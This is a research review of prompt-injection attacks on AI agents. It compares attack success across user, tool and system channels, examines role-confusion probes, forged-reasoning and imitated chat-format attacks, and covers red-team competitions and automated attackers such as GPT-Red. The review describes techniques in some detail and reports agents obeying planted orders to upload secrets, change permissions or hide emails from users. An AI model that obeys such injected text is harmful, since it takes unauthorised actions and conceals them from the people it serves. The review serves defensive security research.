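
Agents that operate a computer through its screen also see everything around a document. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, tested seven of them on copies of Reddit, the file store OwnCloud and the chat program RocketChat. The user wanted help installing software. The attacker added a step that looked minor, such as starring a project, installing an unneeded package or posting the contents of a file. The attack counted as successful if the agent tried to carry out this step, even if it didn't finish.

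The attacks succeeded in 472 of 1,092 runs on Reddit (43.2%), 668 of 1,008 on OwnCloud (66.3%) and 701 of 1,008 on RocketChat (69.5%). Each agent started on the page that contained the attack, so the differences don't come from agents failing to find it.

They offer two explanations. A Reddit page is full of other threads, comments and buttons, which may distract the model from the attack, while the other two services display it more prominently. On RocketChat, a model playing the attacker also talks to the agent, and agents may tend to go along with someone who sounds knowledgeable.

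The results by instruction type only partly support the second explanation. When the user stated just a goal, attacks succeeded in roughly 77% of runs on OwnCloud and 76% on RocketChat, so conversation added nothing. When the user also prescribed the steps, the rates were about 52% and 63%. A live attacker may therefore help mainly when the agent has to be persuaded to abandon a clear procedure. Success rates were lowest on Reddit in both cases, at about 56% and 29%.

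The experiment can't confirm either explanation, because the services differed in more than clutter and conversation. Each had its own tasks, suited to how people use it. The attacker on RocketChat could also respond over several turns, whereas the text on Reddit and OwnCloud was fixed. The researchers could have tested clutter by showing the same Reddit post with and without the surrounding page, and conversation by putting the same fixed message in a RocketChat channel where nobody would reply.

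Relevance may matter as well as clutter. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) put attacks in different sections of a test site with user profiles. Nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick were in the About section, where people describe themselves at length. In that section, telling the agent where to look raised the success rate from 52% to 59%, although such directions generally lowered it elsewhere.

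Asking the user for confirmation didn't help against these attacks. In a smaller test on Reddit and OwnCloud, four agents could check with a simulated novice user before acting. The attack success rate rose in all eight combinations of agent and service, by 7.8 points on average. The simulated user approved most of the requests, and three real non-experts approved 69–77% of similar ones. Checking with the user is therefore a better defence when the attacker wants something a layperson would recognise as wrong, such as emailing the whole inbox to a stranger.

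### Choosing between the user role and the tool role

There is little dispute that untrusted text should be kept out of the most trusted roles. According to PromptArmor, a security company, OpenAI advises developers who build agents with its tools not to put untrusted text in developer messages. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of chatbot plugins for websites, found that injections in the user role worked less well than those in the assistant or system role for every attack goal it tested. Estévez's experiment produced the same ranking but had no tool role, so it supports keeping documents out of the system message but doesn't show that the user's message is the best alternative.

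For agents that act on instructions, the evidence suggests that tool results are a safer channel than pasted documents. In the closest comparison of the two, Syed and Yasaei's injections succeeded less than half as often in a tool result as in an email that the user had pasted. When a user pastes a document, the model also has to work out from the text alone where the user's request ends and the outsider's document begins.

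Evidence from judge models suggests the opposite, at least for those that answer without extended reasoning. A judge has to evaluate the document, so an attack can succeed by getting it to accept a false claim, and labeling the document as tool output may even make that claim more convincing.

Besides the choice of role, Anthropic's guide advises developers to state where the content came from, warn Claude in the system prompt that the content is untrusted, and encode it in JSON, a data format that clearly marks where a string begins and ends. It advises against putting the developer's own instructions in tool results, since Claude may ignore them there. In the maths grading task, 28% of attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded with the mock tool and a warning, the lowest rate for that model in any layout. On Haiku 4.5, 85% of attacks succeeded with the same combination, compared with 43% when Gros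 and Gleave put everything in a single user message.

In its security advice for Agent Framework developers, Microsoft treats both user input and tools as possible attack routes. Developers still have to assign each document to one of the two, and Gros and Gleave think the existing roles make this harder than it should be. A role has to indicate both where text came from and how far to trust it, yet a tool may return a reliable calculation or a stranger's email. They suggest a separate way to mark text that a model may read but should never obey. That would address injected instructions, but a judge would still have to decide whether to believe the text's claims.

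## Text that imitates another role

GPT-5.4 obeyed the same payload far more often when it appeared in a README file than in a data file, although both files reached the model as tool results. Most models in ASPI followed an attack more often in a reply they had asked for than in an ordinary result. The role label was the same in each pair, so something else in the text or its setting affected how much authority the models gave the text.

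Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mostly from how a passage sounds, and that the role label has little influence when the two disagree. They call this failure role confusion. On their account, an order hidden in a web page works because it sounds like a user's message, so the model gives it a user's authority.

Behaviour alone can't confirm this, because a model that obeys a web page may have mistaken the instruction for the user's, or may have recognised that it came from a tool and obeyed anyway. To distinguish these cases, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage.

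### How a role probe works

A role probe is a linear classifier that uses a model's activations at a token to estimate which role label surrounds that token. Ordinary conversations would make poor training data because user messages tend to look like questions, so the classifier could learn to recognise questions instead of the user label.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by training on web text unrelated to conversations. For each model, they took 250 passages and made five copies of each, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. (Reasoning is the working that many models write before they answer, and it has its own markers.) The copies have identical words, so only the label can make the activations differ. Some labels need extra text before the passage, so they added filler to the other copies to keep the positions comparable.

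They then ran every copy through the model and recorded the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, leaving out the markers themselves. At each layer they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role $r$ and gives the probability

$$P(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{r'})}.$$

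A passage's user score, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness", is the average probability of the user role over the passage. Reasoning and tool scores are calculated the same way. The main results come from the middle layers.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with GPT-OSS 20B. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. The probe was not trained on conversations, so this was a good sign that it worked. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% for reasoning and 2% for user.

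A classifier was therefore responding to writing style, even though it was trained only on the effects of labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that style has a stronger effect than the label.

### User text under a tool label

To test this on a larger scale, they took 200 conversations containing messages from real users and had each of four models write its own replies. They measured the users' text under its correct label and again with the whole conversation labelled as tool output, the label an injected command would have.

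| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the label lowered the user scores by only 3 to 12 points, to 76–88% (third column). They would have been close to zero if the models had relied on the label. The assistant's text was even less affected, with assistant scores of 85–98% under the tool label.

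This test placed the user's words among other turns of a conversation, but in real attacks an injected command usually sits in the middle of a web page. When Ye and colleagues measured commands hidden in 100 web pages, the results looked less extreme, with an average user score of 51% and an average tool score of 33%.

A user score of 88% is the probe's output on a kind of text it was not trained on, and doesn't mean that the model assigns an 88% probability to the text coming from the user. The probe shows that labels and style push activations in a shared direction, but this doesn't establish that the model no longer represents the label, which could also be encoded in a form the probe doesn't measure.

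### Forged reasoning

If style confers authority, imitating the model's own reasoning should work best, because a model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another model write passages in the style of the target's reasoning, each concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They added each passage to the request in an ordinary user message.

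On 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while forged reasoning succeeded about 60% of the time on average. Its success rate was above 80% on the two GPT-OSS models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. Forged reasoning also worked when placed in a tool result. In this test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an order to upload a file of secrets. The order alone succeeded in 0–2% of cases on most models and 26% on GPT-OSS 20B. With forged reasoning attached, it succeeded in 56–70% of cases.

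Two further tests count against the explanation that the forged passage works by giving the model a persuasive argument for complying. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, nearly as often as plausible ones (63%). When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording also lowered the forged text's reasoning score on GPT-OSS 20B from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%.

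These rates are for models from late 2025. In an online account of the research, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the attack. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, the models are still judging text by its style.

### Role scores and attack success

The reasoning score also predicted which forgeries would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 jailbreak attempts by the forged text's score, measured before the model wrote anything. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. Half of the attempts were the reworded versions, though, so the trend partly repeats the finding that rewording makes the attack fail.

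A test with ordinary prompt injections is more informative because the command stayed the same. The researchers put one command, to upload a secret file, into 212 frames. Some frames labeled the text in plain words as coming from the user or a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some contained no hint of a role. The researchers hid the framed command in web pages, ran 1,000 attacks on GPT-OSS 20B and measured the user score of the command without its frame. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

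Frames that claim to come from the user might work better for reasons unrelated to the score. To allow for this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with the role that each frame declared. If $p$ is the probability of success and $U$ the user score on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}},$$

where $D_{\text{user}}$ and $D_{\text{tool}}$ equal 1 if the frame declares that role and 0 otherwise. A rise of 10 points in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% success rate to about 65%. The score therefore predicts success even among frames that declare the same role.

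The result is still a correlation. The researchers changed the text, which changed both the score and the behaviour, but a frame could affect each one separately. A stronger test would keep the text fixed and change the model's internal representation of the text's role. All 1,000 attacks arrived in tool results, so the experiment explains why some injections succeed more often than others within one channel but doesn't measure the channel's own effect.

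### Imitated chat formatting

An attacker can copy the formatting around a role's messages as well as their style. A well-built system never converts text from a user or a tool into a chat template's control tokens, also called special tokens. If a web page contains the characters of a control token, the model receives them as several ordinary tokens. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested whether such imitations work anyway. It kept the words of a standard injection and arranged them to look like a new system message and user message in the target model's format.

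The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks of attacks in tool results.

| Model | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, imitated format | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, imitated format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
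| Kimi K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok 2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

Formatting mattered even more when the payload was an invented conversation in which the user gradually asks for the attacker's goal. On InjecAgent, this conversation succeeded 7.7% of the time on average when plain words named the speaker of each turn, and 52.3% when it used the model's own format. Both versions contain text that sounds like a user and is labeled as one, so the difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that style alone decides the role.

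The attack's format also had to be close to the model's own. GLM 4.5 obeyed 57.3% of InjecAgent attacks written in its own format and at most 0.3% of those written in any other model's format. When Chang and colleagues replaced the characters in the markers with look-alikes from other alphabets, attack success on AgentDojo fell to about the plain-text rate on all three models they tested.

Some of the effect may come from real markers. If a company's software turns the typed characters into the actual special token, the attacker has forged the label rather than imitated it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on four open-weight model families in which the attack worked less well without real special tokens. Forged labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues also altered a random tenth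 of the characters in the markers, which should break most exact matches, and the attack still did better than plain text.

### Position and task in place of role

Models can also learn to use cues unrelated to imitation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained Llama 3 8B to follow the system message and treat the user's message only as material to work on. In one example, the system message asks the model to classify a question, and the user's message is a question the model might otherwise answer. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't succeed later by recognising them.

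The training raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 10% to 90% on one set. The researchers also swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. A model that relied on the messages' roles should have responded differently, but the outputs stayed largely the same. The model had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

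Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model more robust, but it then learned a different shortcut, which was to treat whatever came first as the system's instruction. When the researchers put a few harmless sentences, such as a reminder to be truthful, before the main instruction in the system message, the model's accuracy on one type of attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that the model uses to keep track of word order. The harmless sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after the instruction.

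Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS 20B, which they hadn't trained. They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in. The unlabelled text at the start had system scores near 100%, while the real system message scored about 5%. This may help explain why models are less likely to follow developers' instructions in long prompts. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, system and user scores together were a better predictor than prompt length of which instruction the model would follow, though far from perfect.

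### Why the channel still matters

A payload keeps its style when it moves to another channel, so if style always outweighed the role label, matched payloads would succeed at similar rates across channels. Some models do behave this way. In ASPI, DeepSeek V3.2 followed instructions in ordinary tool results about as readily as its user's requests. But Claude Opus 4.7 rarely obeyed instructions in tool results in ASPI, and Claude Opus 5 obeyed Fisher's order only when it appeared in a user message.

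The gaps can be too large for role scores to explain, even on the kind of model that Ye and colleagues studied. On GPT-OSS 20B, the tool label lowered the user score by 12 points, which should roughly halve the odds of success according to their regression. In Syed and Yasaei's test, moving an injection from the user's message to a tool result cut the odds of success to about a fifth for the agent-native group, which includes GPT-OSS 20B. The comparison is crude because the regression covers different attacks and only one model, but it suggests that labels affect behaviour in ways the role score misses.

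Labels probably matter most when the text gives few other clues. The probe depends on this, since it could learn from web passages only because the labels affected the activations. A short, neutral order resembles those passages more than a chatty request does, so the label may influence it more.

Models may also have learned to recognise attacks. Ye and colleagues think this is the main reason that models resist known injections, and that they fail when someone rewords them. But recognition alone can't explain why the same text works better in one channel than another, because a model that only looked for suspicious wording would refuse it in every channel. *The Illusion of Role Separation* describes an example in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on instruction-hierarchy data, then inserted a sentence telling it to ignore its restrictions. The model refused the next request 99.8% of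 the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, which had the authority to lift the restrictions. Before this training, the rates were 100% and 74%, so the training made the model refuse more overall but nearly removed its sensitivity to role.

A large gap in attack success between user messages and tool results suggests that the model has learned a rule combining what the text says with where it appears, such as distrusting orders in tool output. Anthropic trains Claude to be sceptical of such orders. To apply this rule, the model needs some signal that the text is tool output, which could be the true label, the surrounding formatting or the tool call just before the text.

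Position could also contribute, since moving a payload usually changes where it sits in the input. It may explain part of any gap between system and user messages, because system messages come first. It is a weaker explanation for low success rates in tool results, which usually come late in the input, because several experiments found that attacks near the end of a text worked better. To separate the effect of position from that of the label, a tester would have to keep every word in the same place and change only the label.

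### Closing the gap with imitation

Edelman and colleagues offer an explanation that fits more of this evidence than style alone does. They distinguish content cues, such as tone and subject, from cues in the structure around a message. In normal training data, both kinds agree with the true label, so a model can learn to use any mixture of them without making mistakes. A model could identify the role just by looking back to the last special token and reading the role after it. Even a very small network could do this, but ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn that method.

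Researchers gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked who had sent a particular passage. The models misidentified the sender when the content was misleading but had no structure, and also when misleading structure surrounded random text. Some models relied more on content and others more on structure, which could be one reason channel gaps differ so much between models.

If models identify the user partly by structure, an attack that copies both the structure and content of a real request should work almost as well as the request itself. Edelman and colleagues compared the two on AgentDojo's office tasks. They allowed any characters in a tool result, so software that filters out imitated markers might resist the attack better.

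| Model | Request from the user | Imitated user in a tool result | Channel gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | −12.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | −4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | −1.7 |

In ASPI, GPT-5.4 often carried out the attackers' goals for the user but never obeyed the standard attack text in an ordinary tool result. The imitation almost eliminated this gap. Opus 5's rates are low in both columns because it often refused these goals whoever seemed to ask. When the researchers replaced the attackers' goals with everyday errands, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar, the imitation succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%).

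A channel gap measured with one plain payload can therefore greatly overstate the protection a tool label provides. Protection also depends on which imitations a developer trains against. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B to resist attacks that imitate content, but it remained vulnerable to attacks that imitate structure.

### A check on other models

Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and tested the link to behaviour mainly on the smallest. Gupta and Tembey provide a partial check on two others, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026). They compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts. They calculated each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5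 is no better than guessing.

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, a role probe should pick out successful attacks better than failed ones, and it did on both models. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma, it was 0.802 and 0.757. However, the attacks were inside user messages, and the probe measured how much they resembled system text. The result supports the idea that successful attacks look like a more trusted role, but it doesn't test whether models treat text in a tool result as user text.

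A method that measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the untrusted text did better, reaching 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma for successful attacks. Chang and colleagues had seen a similar shift on GPT-OSS, where imitated formatting raised the attacker's share of the attention paid to the two competing instructions from 49% to 68%. Role confusion may cause this shift, but an attack might also attract attention in some other way.

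The detectors trained to spot the presence of an injection showed the opposite pattern. PIShield, for example, scored 0.898 for failed attacks on Qwen and 0.637 for successful ones. We would expect this if models refuse the attacks they recognise and follow the less obvious ones. But models don't always refuse attacks they recognise. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3 8B that examined 634 steps at which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly noted the risk and still did nothing to avoid it. Better role perception alone might not have prevented those failures.

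## Attacks tailored to each channel in competitions and developers' tests

An attacker who chats with an agent can argue with it over many messages, while one who controls only a product review has a single passage, which the agent reads in the middle of another task. Attackers write differently in these two positions, but researchers deliberately exclude that difference from matched comparisons. In competitions and developers' own tests, attackers can fit the text to the channel, and this can reverse which channel has the higher success rate. On eight of the ten models that Syed and Yasaei tested, an instruction succeeded more often in the user's message than on the tool side. In a large public competition in 2025, however, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded almost five times as often as attacks typed by the user.

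### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI systems, held the competition in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. They competed for $171,800 in prizes.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave the agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave participants a specific violation to cause. In one, the agent was a shopping assistant whose instructions said the user was 14 years old, and the participant had to get it to buy a gun. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw its reply immediately and could revise the attack. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and human experts were available for appeals.

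Participants could attack directly or indirectly. The table gives the share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded.

| Violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting an aim that conflicts with safety guidelines | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
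| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The mix of categories doesn't explain the 21-point gap. There is a gap in each of the three categories that have both figures, and the category with only direct attacks raises the direct average slightly. The gap is widest for prohibited actions (33 points) and narrowest for prohibited content such as malicious code (11 points). A model should refuse to write such content whoever asks, so it makes sense that the channel matters less there.

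The attackers' goals probably explain more. In the paper's examples of direct attacks, the user asks for things that the agent's instructions deny them, such as the gun or another patient's medical records. Its example of an indirect attack is a log entry that gets the agent to change file permissions across a whole system, which an administrator might reasonably request. In most of the matched tests, by contrast, nothing prohibited the user from asking for what the attacker wanted, which is also why ASPI's user-message rates were so high.

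Nobody assigned participants or attack texts to channels at random. The prizes rewarded the number and speed of successes, so participants had good reason to repeat a method that worked. If the more skilled participants preferred indirect attacks, their skill would appear in the table as an effect of the channel.

Counting by session causes another problem, because a session can contain several attempts. If an attack works 3% of the time in either channel, it succeeds in 5.9% of sessions with two independent attempts and 26.3% of sessions with ten. Those figures are close to the competition's two averages, even though the channels in this example are equally vulnerable. The number of attempts per session may have differed less in the competition, but any difference between channels would distort the gap in success rates.

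The overall rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per session. Participants achieved about 62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%, but the rate per session was 12.7%. The per-session rate in turn depends on how many of the sessions were indirect (about a third, judging from the table), so it doesn't estimate the risk to any particular product.

Although attack success rates were low, persistent attackers made every model fail repeatedly in every scenario. The organisers later selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that were not in the competition. A single attack produced a violation in 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attacks were enough to produce a violation in nearly all scenarios.

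One of the most common methods was to write text that looked like a new system message and either added an exception to a rule or replaced the rules. Versions of this method worked on every model and in every scenario. Other participants faked the model's own reasoning or announced that a new session had begun. All of these attacks imitate more trusted text, as do those of Edelman and colleagues.

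### Attacks that the user must not notice

Gray Swan's follow-up covered only indirect attacks and made success harder to achieve. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

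In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call the agent had to make. They could write only one passage, and the agent had one turn to respond, in which it could call several tools.

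In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a model then scored the agent's final reply. The attack failed if the reply revealed the injection or the action, so an agent that sent money to a stranger and then told the user would count as having resisted the attack.

This requirement lowers the rates by different amounts for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions passed the second judge, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by the published rates, but about eight times as vulnerable by the harmful actions alone. Both action rates are approximate because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one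 judge.

Whether disclosure should count as a defence depends on the harm. A user who learns that an email has been marked as read can go back and open it, but one who learns that a password file has left the company can't get it back. The requirement also complicates comparisons between kinds of agent, because one that lists all its actions at the end would look safer than one that gives a short answer, even if the two obeyed attackers equally often.

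The denominator also changed. Participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is sensible because participants presumably held back most of their failures. But the fall from 27.1% in 2025 to single figures in 2026 is not evidence that agents became several times safer, because the 2025 figure counts sessions, with no concealment requirement, and the models and scenarios were different.

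The results also cover three surfaces, meaning kinds of environment in which an agent works.

| Surface | Where the attacker could write | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Fields in a tool's result, such as a message or a review | 4.82% |
| Computer use | Parts of a web page, such as a sidebar or an advert | 3.13% |
| Coding | Code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes | 2.51% |

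The published 95% intervals are narrow, at most 0.2 points either side, but they treat every attempt as independent, even though a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results and only eight of the scenarios involved computer use. Three models couldn't process images, so they were left out of those eight. All three were open-weight models, which generally did worse than the others, so including them might have raised the computer-use average.

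The order of the surfaces also changes between models. Attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against both Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%), which reverses the general order. Dziemian and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as the only exception, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an exception in their figures.

The attackers adapted to the surface. When the researchers ranked the three most successful strategies on each surface, only one strategy, hiding a harmful command in a chain with a harmless one, appeared in more than one ranking. A single text moved between surfaces would therefore fit some of them badly, as Wang and colleagues found when they moved payloads into tool descriptions.

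### OpenAI's automated attacker

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single turn, because participants knew more about the target than real attackers usually would, but a better attacker can exceed that bound. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. In a copy of the competition's environment, it found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers had done so in 13%.

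OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through self-play. GPT-Red controlled a piece of text, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and earned a reward when the defending model failed. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate training data for GPT-5.6.

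In August 2026, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models. In the direct tests, GPT-Red tries to get around a higher-ranked instruction, such as the system message. In the indirect tests, it tries to get an agent to do something outside the user's request. GPT-Red controls only one message in both kinds of test, and the success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defending model.

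The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, with two of its successors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the indirect rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for Astra. Both GPT-6 sources report the share of attacks resisted, converted here to the share that succeeded.

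| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |

Indirect attacks succeeded far more often on all three models, and about 75 times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is better than the competition's because the same attacker worked in both channels and OpenAI counted success per query in both. It still isn't matched, because GPT-Red's text and goals differed between channels, and OpenAI may have trained the models more heavily against one kind of attack.

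OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker that tested it, and continued this approach with Astra. The low attack success rates therefore show how well the training worked against GPT-Red, and a new attacker could succeed more often.

In an outside test, Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI reports that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. That is an improvement of about 3.5 times, compared with 18 times against GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The conversion is rough because an attack that fails once in a scenario is more likely to fail there again, but the gap suggests that much of the progress against GPT-Red doesn't carry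 over to other people's attacks.

Even within one channel, the choice of attacks can reverse a ranking of models. The GPT-5.6 card also has two older tests in which known attacks arrive in tool results. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the attacks delivered through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, but failed on 9.0% of those delivered through search and function calls. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, did worst on the search and function-call test, failing on 10.3% of attacks, but did best against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, failing on 2.94%.

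The average success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to how well an attacker can do after practising. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of its office's vending-machine agent, where failures had no consequences for the attacker, then sent the resulting attack to the real agent. The attack got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

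An automated attacker can also be more effective against some models than others. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a safety test that Gray Swan ran with Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic has also used in its evaluations. If an attacker has learned mainly from attacking Claude models, its success rate on Beam partly measures how well attacks on Claude transfer, and comparing Beam with Claude would tend to be unfair to Claude.

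The direction of the error for Beam itself is harder to guess. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker trained against a strong model may therefore severely test a weaker one but still miss faults that only the weaker one has.

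### Browsers, code and desktops

Anthropic reports attack success rates for each surface, with and without safeguards. These safeguards are software outside the model, with one layer that scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it and another that blocks dangerous actions before they run. In browser tests of Claude Opus 5, the success rate was 3.7% without safeguards and 0% with them, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower rate without safeguards, 0.93%.

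Results for the earlier Opus 4.8 show how much a product can depend on these safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests with the model's reasoning turned on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With reasoning off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 environments. A developer who builds a browser agent on the model without safeguards faces a rate closer to 31.5%, whereas most published comparisons of products would show the lower rate.

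On Gray Swan's benchmark, which mixes surfaces, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5. Astra's rate was 8.5% with the same number of attempts, so Anthropic's models appear to resist these attacks better, if both companies used the same set. But nobody wrote the attacks for these models. Such benchmarks consist of attacks that once worked on some model, and if most of those models were weak, the attacks will rarely work on a strong one. The rates could be considerably higher in a live competition.

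Claude Opus 4.6 once had the largest gap in attack success between surfaces. According to Superalign's summary of the model's system card, no attacks succeeded in coding, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate was nearly 80% without safeguards and above 50% with them.

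The formula for repeated attempts also doesn't fit those last figures. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only near 80%, so about a fifth of the scenarios must have been very hard to break, while others broke easily. A rate for one attempt can't be converted into a rate for 200 without knowing how the successes are spread across scenarios.

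Coding agents and computer-use agents both encounter the attack in outside content they have opened, so the contrast between them shouldn't be read as the effect of a channel. A coding agent usually reads the attack as text, while a computer-use agent sees it in a picture of the screen, among buttons, adverts and other people's messages. Attackers also have different goals to aim for, because a coding agent can run commands and a computer-use agent can click and type. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding conversations, which came from real transcripts, may also have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

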